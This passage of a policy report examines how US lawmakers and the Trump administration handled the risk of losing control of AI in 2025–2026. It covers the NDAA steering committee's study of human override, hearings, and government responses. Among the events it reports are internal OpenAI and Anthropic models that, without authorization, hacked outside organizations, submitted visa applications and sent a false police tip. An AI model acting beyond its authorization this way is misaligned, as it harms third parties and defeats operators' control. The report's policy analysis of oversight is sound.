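The forum is weak evidence about Congress. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, co-hosted it and helped fund it. The forum's rules also kept speakers anonymous, so nobody can attribute these views to Foster or Lieu.

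### The AI Futures Steering Committee

Congress passes a National Defense Authorization Act every year to set defense policy. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (*The NDAA*, 2026) count nearly two dozen AI provisions in the act for fiscal year 2026, which became law in December 2025.

One provision began as *S. 2604* (2025), a Senate bill that Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, introduced five weeks after the select committee's hearing. The bill would have required the Pentagon to create an "Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee". In March of that year, the subcommittee Rounds chaired had heard Jim Mitre describe an AGI breaking "out of the box".

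Lawmakers put a version of this into the defense act but called it the Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee. The committee's duties still include AGI, though Lawfare points out that the act doesn't define the term. The deputy defense secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs lead the committee, and most of the other members are senior officers and under secretaries.

The law is in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), an entry in an online archive of AI laws. It gives the committee six jobs:

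1. Write a policy for evaluating, adopting and governing AI more advanced than anything that exists, including AGI.
2. Forecast which technologies could lead to AGI.
3. Assess where adversaries are heading, including any pursuit of AGI.
4. Study how advanced AI would affect military networks and the people who command them.
5. Develop a strategy for adopting and overseeing such AI, with guardrails.
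6. Find ways to defend against adversaries' use of it.

Loss of control comes up most clearly in the committee's fifth job, which is to assess how AI would affect commanders, including "the capability for humans to override artificial intelligence" by technical or other means. The task has named officials and a deadline, and a good study of it could be very useful.

But the law doesn't address what happens if the AI resists. An override that works on an obedient system could fail on one that has copied itself elsewhere. The guardrails are meant to preserve human decision-making only "to the extent practical", and the harm they must prevent is misuse. The committee's first job includes "risk mitigation", so it could study misalignment, but the law doesn't require it to.

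The Pentagon had to set up the committee by April 1, 2026. It must meet at least every three months, and the deputy secretary must send Congress a report, with a public version, by January 31, 2027. The law expires at the end of that year.

As of June 30, 2026, Basumallik and colleagues found no public evidence that the committee existed or had met, though the Pentagon doesn't have to announce either. The committee has no staff or budget of its own, and it might meet only three or four times before the report is due. Its members are very busy and may leave the work to subordinates. A report could satisfy the law and still leave out hard questions, such as who could order an AGI switched off during a war.

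One senator, Indiana Republican Jim Banks, has pressed the Pentagon about loss of control. In March 2026 he wrote to Defense Secretary Hegseth, asking for a staff briefing within 60 days and suggesting six subjects for the committee. His office published the letter in *Banks Outlines Priorities for Pentagon's U.S.—China AI Strategy as Tech Rivalry Intensifies* (2026).

Banks's letter is well informed, but all six of its subjects are about China. He asked whether AI could become so good at AI research that progress suddenly sped up, how China might sabotage American projects, and how the Pentagon would detect secret Chinese data centers. He asked whether self-improving AI could give one country "an enduring AI lead", but not whether that country would still control the AI. He also asked how Chinese officials think about the risks of AGI, and didn't ask the Pentagon for its own view of them.

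### Other defense provisions

The same act requires the Pentagon to create a standard way of assessing its AI models by June 2027 and to assess its major systems by January 2028. A system counts as major only if at least 500 people in the department use it in a year and it is no longer in research or testing. An AGI in its first months might have a few dozen users in a laboratory, so the Pentagon wouldn't have to assess it under this rule.

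Another provision calls for security standards for companies that supply the Pentagon with AI. Officials must weigh the standards' benefits against the drawbacks of slowing AI down. Basumallik and colleagues expect officials to favor speed, because Hegseth wrote in January 2026 that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He may have used "alignment" more loosely than researchers do. If he meant what they mean, this is the clearest statement by a senior hawk that he knows about the danger and accepts it.

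Congress has also made the Pentagon report on autonomous weapons. Within 30 days, the department must tell the defense committees if it waives its autonomous weapons directive and brief them if it changes it. Through 2029, it must also report every year on the lethal autonomous weapons it approves and deploys. These rules would help lawmakers notice if the Pentagon loosened its safeguards, but they don't let lawmakers block such a change.

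In June 2026 Pat Harrigan, a North Carolina Republican, proposed an AGI Preparedness Initiative for the Pentagon in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*. Some Republicans who work on defense therefore expect AGI and want the military to be ready for it, though readiness can mean adopting AGI quickly as well as being able to stop it.

### The hearings of 2026

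The select committee returned to AI on April 16, 2026, in a hearing on how China steals it. *Chairman Moolenaar's Opening Statement* (2026) concentrated on smuggled chips. In *Transcript of Representative André Carson's Opening Statement*, Carson, an Indiana Democrat, warned of censorship and surveillance if Chinese models won. He also attacked the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic, saying that "killing Claude doesn't help us beat China".

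*Ranking Member Khanna and Select Committee Democrats Question Witnesses During Hearing* (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026) summarizes the Democrats' questions. Khanna, by then the senior Democrat, asked whether the government's AI testing center needed strengthening, and Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute agreed. Carson asked whether China would be as careful as Anthropic had been with Mythos, which the company had withheld because hackers could use it. Tokuda, who had asked about American systems the year before, was now worried that China had "no guardrails". None of the summarized questions is about an AI escaping its operators' control.

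The Senate Banking Committee held its AI hearing on June 11. In Quaggin (2026), *US lawmakers warn next revolution in AI race must be in America*, Banks says that no contest matters more for America's future than beating China in AI. Tim Scott, the committee's Republican chairman, said the country couldn't let China gain a technological edge. *At AI Hearing, Warren Probes Witnesses on National Security, Economic Risks* (Senate Banking Committee, 2026) quotes Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, as saying that Congress can't be a bystander "as the risks from AI grow nearer". She was concerned about American chips reaching China and about unregulated technology companies. Her phrase could include loss of control but doesn't mention it specifically.

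On June 25, exactly a year after the hearing with the *Matrix* clip, the select committee met to discuss economic espionage. Witnesses warned that China was now stealing AI advances (Magnier, 2026, *US hearing warns Chinese economic espionage now targets AI*).

At a House Oversight roundtable that spring, John McGuire, a Virginia Republican and former Navy SEAL, worried that a model might keep American forces from taking lethal action because it had reached its own conclusion about what was moral, Newsday reports. This is the "always" half of the always/never dilemma, in which a weapon must always work when ordered and never work without orders. Training a model never to refuse would address his fear but not the risk of a model acting without orders.

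### The joint report on Chinese models

On November 20, 2026, the Republican chairmen of the select committee and the Homeland Security Committee published the results of a seven-month investigation into American companies' use of Chinese AI. The House Select Committee on the CCP's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), which announced the results, warned that China was trying to get those companies "addicted". The investigators had questioned Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor, all of which had attracted attention for how they used AI models.

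The fifth finding sounds like alignment research. The House Homeland Security Committee warns that as Chinese models become more capable, their behavior can differ "in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect". This could mean that China planted the behavior, that the model has ordinary flaws such as insecure code, or that it learned aims nobody intended.

The chairmen were probably thinking mainly of Chinese influence, and secondly of security flaws. In their foreword they write that a company adopting a model also takes in "the influence of those who developed and trained it", and that these developers increasingly "answer to Beijing". The other main danger they describe is misuse. They point out that one Chinese model can build complete cyberattacks by itself, and that anyone can remove its safeguards for a few thousand dollars. The five groups of recommendations cover building American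 alternatives, tracking which models companies use, sharing threat information, punishing illicit copying, and working with allies.

Ordinary tests could miss such behavior in an American model too, just as they could miss the hidden triggers that worried Mahmood. The chairmen have a fair reason to treat Chinese models differently, because a hostile government may have influenced the training and American officials can't inspect it. That justifies testing Chinese models more, but it doesn't justify assuming that American ones are safe. The chairmen also mention that America is "racing to build 'Super Intelligence'", and they complain that Beijing is using stolen work to catch up.

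### Sorting the record

| Case | What it does about loss of control | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Romney framework and bill, 2024 | Nothing; it would have limited misuse | Silence |
| Select committee hearing, June 2025 | Four members raised it | Mention |
| Krishnamoorthi's AGI Safety Act, 2025 | Would require AGI to be aligned | Binding limit, proposed |
| Hawley and Blumenthal's bill, 2025 | Would ban deployment by companies that refuse testing | Binding limit, proposed |
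| Capitol forum, September 2025 | Participants discussed it and suggested plans | Mention |
| Defense act for 2026 | Orders a study of whether humans can override AI | Assigned task |
| Banks's letter, March 2026 | Asks only about China | Silence |
| Select committee hearing, April 2026 | Published statements concern theft, chips and misuse | Silence in those statements |
| Senate Banking hearing, June 2026 | Warren warned of growing risks | Mention at most |
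| Joint House report, November 2026 | Warns of hidden behavior in Chinese models | Mention at most |

The strongest measures are proposals, and the only one in the table that became law is the study.

Few members of Congress in this record openly dismiss the fear of losing control of AI. Most who don't share it talk about something else. The clearest example of open dismissal dates back to 2023, when Jay Obernolte, a California Republican with a master's degree in AI, told a reporter that he spent a surprising amount of time explaining to colleagues that AI's main dangers wouldn't come from evil robots.

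### Do hawks accept the risk, or use it against China?

Hawks may be coming to accept that America could lose control of its own AI, or they may raise the danger mainly when it helps them argue for measures against China. One way to tell is to check whether a member of Congress's concern covers American AI, and whether the proposed remedy would restrain Americans.

| Member | Does the concern cover American AI? | Would the remedy restrain Americans? |
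|---|---|---|
| Krishnamoorthi (Democrat) | Yes | Yes |
| Hawley (Republican) and Blumenthal (Democrat) | Yes | Yes |
| Tokuda (Democrat) | Yes | She proposed none |
| Dunn (Republican) | Yes | He proposed none |
| Nathaniel Moran (Republican) | Yes | No, he asked for a red line for China |

The second column suggests that these members accept loss of control as a real risk. All of them have said publicly that an American system might not obey, and if they only wanted arguments against China, Chinese theft would have been a better one. Hawley would even restrict the companies that are supposed to win the race for America.

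The third column shows that, outside the two bills, members' concern about American systems led to little more than questions, while their concern about China led to chip controls, bans on Chinese models and a long investigation. Attention to loss of control also seems to have faded. The select committee raised it most openly in June 2025, and its published work in 2026 is mostly about theft and dependence on Chinese models. If hawks were steadily coming to accept the risk, attention would probably have grown, especially after American companies' experimental agents broke out and attacked other firms.

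This may be partly because the House created the select committee to investigate China, so a member who wants to discuss misaligned AI there has to connect it to China. The committees that oversee the Pentagon or commerce would be a fairer test, and Rounds and Hawley both worked outside the select committee.

On balance, some hawks in Congress believe that loss of control is a real danger, but few have changed the policies they support because of it. That belief better explains the questions they ask, while rivalry with China explains most of their legislation. The steering committee's report, due on January 31, 2027, could change this assessment. The Pentagon's leaders will have to tell Congress publicly whether people can override the most advanced AI, and their answer will have to cover American systems because American commanders would use those.

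## How the executive branch responded when AI systems acted without authorization

Officials have often set aside the risk of losing control of AI because nobody could demonstrate it. In 2025, for instance, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told the American AI testing center to study demonstrable risks. In 2026, American companies disclosed that their models had broken into other organizations' computers without being told to. If the lack of evidence had been officials' only reason, their policies should have changed after these disclosures.

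### What the companies disclosed

*The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a report from the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, dates the first disclosures to July, when OpenAI and Anthropic each revealed that internal models had hacked outside organizations. OpenAI's case involved Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Both developers paused training on their new models, strengthened safeguards and then largely restarted training.

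Axios reported on August 18 that OpenAI was pausing some of its training for two weeks. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. On October 9 Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of which belonged to US government agencies. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that one model under test had submitted visa applications. Another had sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, and Fortune reported that the police called the two-month delay in telling them "unacceptable". Anthropic described the overall impact as minimal but cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

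None of these incidents meets the International AI Safety Report's definition of loss of control, because the companies regained control of their systems without enormous cost. They are still evidence that an American model can act against its developer's wishes without an enemy directing it, a possibility most of the hawks' documents had left out. Helen Toner, who runs CSET and used to sit on OpenAI's board, called the Hugging Face attack "by far the most visceral evidence" so far of what losing control could look like.

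More than 1,300 employees of leading AI developers signed a letter warning that AI could soon advance faster than anyone's ability to understand or control it. They asked the US government to support an international effort to "deliberately pace" the automation of AI research, but didn't say what that would involve. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter without committing to a formal pause.

### What officials worried about in June

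Trump signed an executive order on frontier models on June 2, before the first disclosures, so it indicates what the administration was already worried about.

The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary arrangement with developers. Under the arrangement, a company can ask whether a model it is developing counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides, using a classified process that measures how good the model is at cyberattacks. If the model qualifies, the company can let the government examine it for up to 30 days before giving it to other trusted partners. The government and the company choose those partners together, so that organizations running critical infrastructure can strengthen their defenses early.

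Trump postponed an earlier version of the order in May, and the final version cut the review from 90 days to 30, according to Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* (2026) attributes the withdrawal of the earlier version to concerns that it could make the United States less competitive in AI. The final order also states that it doesn't authorize any mandatory license for developing or releasing a model.

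The order doesn't mention loss of control. Models qualify for review based on their hacking ability, regardless of whether they obey instructions. The 30 days count back from a planned release, but the models that attacked outside organizations were internal. A developer could therefore have followed the whole arrangement and still had the same accidents.

Another part of the order directs the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting anyone who "utilizes AI" to break into computers, including by employing AI agents. This assumes that someone intended the break-in. It is hard to identify that person when a model under test attacks a company on its own. The White House did address obedience three days later, when NSPM-11 called for steerable military AI, but only in systems that national security agencies adopted.

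### Secret limits on new models

In practice, the administration went further than the June order. The Center for American Progress describes a "secret, de facto licensing system" for American models. It says the government applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which took them off the market for weeks, and got OpenAI to agree to a controlled release of GPT-5.6.

The think tank often criticizes Trump, but an Axios journalist with sources in the government and the companies reached a similar conclusion. In *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, VandeHei (2026) reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models, and that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew.

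The companies lost weeks of sales because of these limits. Because the rules are secret, outsiders can't tell whether officials have ever held back a model for ignoring instructions. The June order suggests that officials mostly look at hacking ability. They would presumably object if a review found that a model resisted its operators, but no published rule requires reviewers to look for this.

The limits should also bother China hawks. The Center for American Progress says the limits exempt Chinese open-weight models, so American developers face more restrictions in the United States than their Chinese competitors do. The administration considered acting against the Chinese models but had not done so by September, after American technology companies objected.

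### From "hoax" to "guardrails"

On September 14, after the first disclosures, Trump called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. Less than two weeks later, *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) noted that he had repeatedly dismissed the idea that AI could threaten humanity.

At the end of September, Trump hosted AI executives at the White House, where they signed a voluntary accord to police themselves. He has called the accord "morally binding", but no court could enforce it. On October 4 he announced a task force. In early November he told reporters "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they didn't leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters. On November 19, Bloomberg reported, he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation".

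Trump's tone changed a good deal in two months, but it is less clear that his view of disobedient AI did. The "bad elements" could be hackers or terrorists, and he could want guardrails against them while still thinking that talk of extinction is a hoax. Safeguards that impose little burden easily meet his condition about China, but one that delayed the best American model for six months might not. The hawks who fear losing control say they may need that kind of safeguard.

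### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump named the task force the Super Intelligence Force, after the term he now prefers for all AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead* (2026) lists three other leaders: Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who fought Anthropic; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. They report to Trump and his chief of staff. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) also lists Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as members.

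When he announced the group, Trump put American leadership first and protecting Americans' interests second. *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (The News International, 2026) points out that he didn't say what powers it would have. According to Curi's *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (2026), part of the group's job is internal diplomacy, because the Cabinet is "fiercely divided" over AI.

The group adopted its charter at its first official meeting on October 15, according to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). That gave it 120 days, until about February 12, 2027, to decide how the government should handle AI. The same week as the meeting, the four leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" or "inadequate corrective action". Stan presents Anthropic's visa applications as the group's first case.

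Two projects came out of that meeting and the days around it. Michael will build a system for companies to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards) and other problems. The president's science advisers will write a report on AI risk covering cybersecurity, biological and other dual-use dangers, and "model control and accountability". The group didn't discuss any new laws or rules.

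Breaches, hacks and jailbreaks are things people do to a model, so a model that acts by itself would have to come under "other problems". The group could hardly exclude such a case, since one had prompted the warning. "Model control" might also cover it, but the term could mean whether operators can stop a model or which company is responsible for it.

Michael, who will run the reporting system, spent much of the year arguing that Anthropic might sabotage its own model. He will now depend on Anthropic and its competitors to report their failures candidly. After that dispute, a company may wonder whether an honest report of strange behavior will count against it when the Pentagon next buys AI. The threat to punish late reports gives companies a reason to report, but only for incidents that the government would eventually discover.

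### Why an intelligence chief?

VandeHei thinks the NSA's quiet work on unreleased models almost certainly influenced the choice of Clayton, because the director of national intelligence oversees the agency. He also describes the NSA as the only federal agency with the skills and staff to find the best models' weaknesses by deliberately attacking them. If he's right, putting a civilian department in charge would have separated the decision-makers from the people who could test the models.

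Clayton's leadership might also get hawks to listen, for the same reason that a "security" institute may reach people who dismiss "safety".

One drawback is that intelligence officials who learned why a model had ignored its instructions might classify the answer, and other developers would have to learn it from their own accidents. Plane crash investigators, by contrast, publish the cause so that every airline can fix the same fault. Intelligence officials are also used to looking for foreign adversaries, so they might search for a culprit who doesn't exist.

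Clayton's job title shouldn't carry too much weight, though. He is a lawyer who chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission in Trump's first term, and much of that job was making companies tell investors bad news promptly. The demand that AI companies report incidents quickly resembles that work more than it resembles spying. Ferguson's commission can also investigate companies and sue them, which an intelligence chief can't do.

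### What the United States and China discussed

While the administration was deciding what to do at home, it was also negotiating with Beijing, and the proposals it raised in those talks were about misuse. In late August Bessent, who led for the United States, previewed an agenda of guardrails to keep powerful AI away from "non-state actors" such as terrorists and criminals. American officials also floated asking both countries' companies to police themselves and share information about AI-linked cyberattacks.

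Chinese state television set two conditions. The two governments should first distinguish "a genuine security threat" from ordinary technological competition, and Washington should show that any rules would bind American companies, starting with Anthropic. The second condition was partly a debating point, but the Center for American Progress suggests a serious reason for it. Chinese leaders probably believe they can manage their own developers, and may be more afraid that an American company, under pressure from competitors and investors, will rush out something it can't control.

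On September 8 Bessent rejected a slowdown, saying, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." That argument would no longer hold if China agreed to pause. The think tank therefore wanted him to ask Chinese officials directly whether they would consider slowing down, and it proposed five results for the September meetings.

| What the Center for American Progress proposed | What came out of the September summit |
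|---|---|
| A "red phone" for urgent AI safety concerns | A channel for AI incidents, with no public list of what counts as one |
| A shared definition of a "genuine security threat" | No reported definition |
| A regular working group on slowing development | A dialogue on "risks and benefits", due to meet by November |
| Open publication of research on alignment and control | No reported agreement |
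| A joint presidential statement about loss of control | No reported statement, though Xi said AI must develop under human control |

Both governments confirmed the channel, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Its usefulness depends on details such as what each side would have to report, which Berkowitz (2026) found missing in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. Suppose an American model under test broke into a Chinese bank. A call from Washington within the hour could keep Beijing from treating the break-in as an American attack. If the two sides haven't agreed to report such cases, officials might spend that hour arguing about whether to admit the break-in.

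The White House said the two countries had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", so an "SI incident" could involve anything from a faulty chatbot to a system far more capable than people.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Bessent said the next day that they had agreed people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". The agreement is broader than the Biden-Xi agreement of 2024, which covered only nuclear launches. But Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the new agreement will work.

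"Involved" could mean that a person approves each attack or, as the Pentagon's current directive allows, only sets a weapon's limits beforehand. The administration probably means the second, given what its diplomats tried to delete from the United Nations draft in September. The agreement also restricts what governments may order. It would help against a system that acts without authorization only if the two militaries set up their weapons so that none could fire without a person.

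Bessent defended the agreement by saying it had "nothing to do with competition" and that keeping the American lead was the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The Commerce Department had tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips that same week. The administration got the agreement without giving up anything in the AI race, so it is easier for hawks to support, but it is also a weaker sign of how much they fear losing control.

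### The pause that the NSA asked for

Bessent said in September that the United States couldn't pause because China wouldn't. Yet within a few months the government asked American companies to pause one kind of research, even though China had not promised to do the same.

Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the NSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation that their models were advancing much faster than expected on the mathematics behind encryption. VandeHei reports that the companies hadn't broken it but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to stop this research and to confine any further work to a small team coordinating closely with the agency (Faisal 2026, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*). It isn't clear whether all the companies complied. On December 5, OpenAI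 and Anthropic said they had found weaknesses in some widely used encryption, that these posed no immediate threat, and that they had restricted access to the findings, but they didn't announce a pause.

The NSA feared that the models would succeed and that China might steal the results, not that a model would disobey. The agency breaks codes, so its request for a small, supervised team could mean that it wanted to keep a valuable weapon for itself. But it also publicly urged companies to upgrade their encryption, which would make any such weapon less useful.

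Bessent's argument didn't apply because pausing alone makes sense when a country's own research is a large part of the danger. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose China has a 10 percent chance of finding a way to break the encryption by itself this year, and an independent 30 percent chance of stealing one if American companies keep working on it. The total risk is then 37 percent. If the Americans stop, it falls to 10 percent, even though China continues its own work.

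Alignment researchers say the same about AGI, that if an American company loses control of a system, Americans are in danger whatever China does. A hawk can reasonably reply that pausing work on AGI would risk much more than pausing work on breaking encryption. The United States doesn't need to be first at breaking encryption to be safe, because it can switch to newer standards that the reported weaknesses don't affect. That pause could end when enough organizations had switched. Stopping work on AGI might give up a military lead, and nobody knows what would have to happen before work could safely resume.

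That reply is reasonable, but it replaces "we can't pause because China won't", which is a reason never to stop alone, with "this pause would do more harm than good". Whether that is true depends on how likely an American system is to escape control and how much a delay would reduce that chance. Hawks have mostly avoided estimating either.

### Did the incidents change policy?

The executive branch did respond when AI systems acted without authorization, but less than the activity in Washington suggests. The levels below rate each response only on what it did about AI acting against its operators' wishes.

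| Response in 2026 | Reason for the rating | Level |
|---|---|---|
| June 2 executive order | Covers hacking ability and human criminals | Silence |
| Holding back new models | Actual limits, but no public sign that they concern disobedience | Silence, as far as the public knows |
| Trump's "hoax" remark | Rejects the danger | Below the scale |
| Super Intelligence Force | Michael must build a reporting system, and advisers must study "model control" | Assigned task |
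| Trump's November remarks | Accept guardrails without saying against what | Mention at most |
| Incident channel and dialogue with China | Officials must discuss risks, but haven't defined an incident | Assigned task, loosely |
| Shenzhen agreement on military AI | Rules out autonomous AI in major military actions, with no public means of enforcement | Binding limit, announced |
| NSA's cryptography request | Concerns theft and misuse | Silence |

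The incidents probably prompted the administration to start assigning tasks on AI systems that act without authorization. Its June order on frontier models did not address models acting on their own, but by mid-October four senior officials were demanding that companies report such behavior. The timing fits this explanation, and the officials apparently took up Anthropic's case first. Other pressures may have contributed, including the employees' letter and the approaching summit with Xi.

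Officials have responded much more firmly to models' capabilities than to their unauthorized actions. They kept models off the market and asked for a halt to research when they feared that hackers or China would benefit. After models attacked outside organizations, officials asked for faster notification and commissioned a report, while the developers decided when to pause and restart. One innocent explanation is that officials acted on what they could measure, since the NSA has decades of experience judging cyberattacks but no comparable way to judge a model's aims. Clayton's group could narrow that gap by February if it decided what a developer must show before restarting a model that has acted without authorization.
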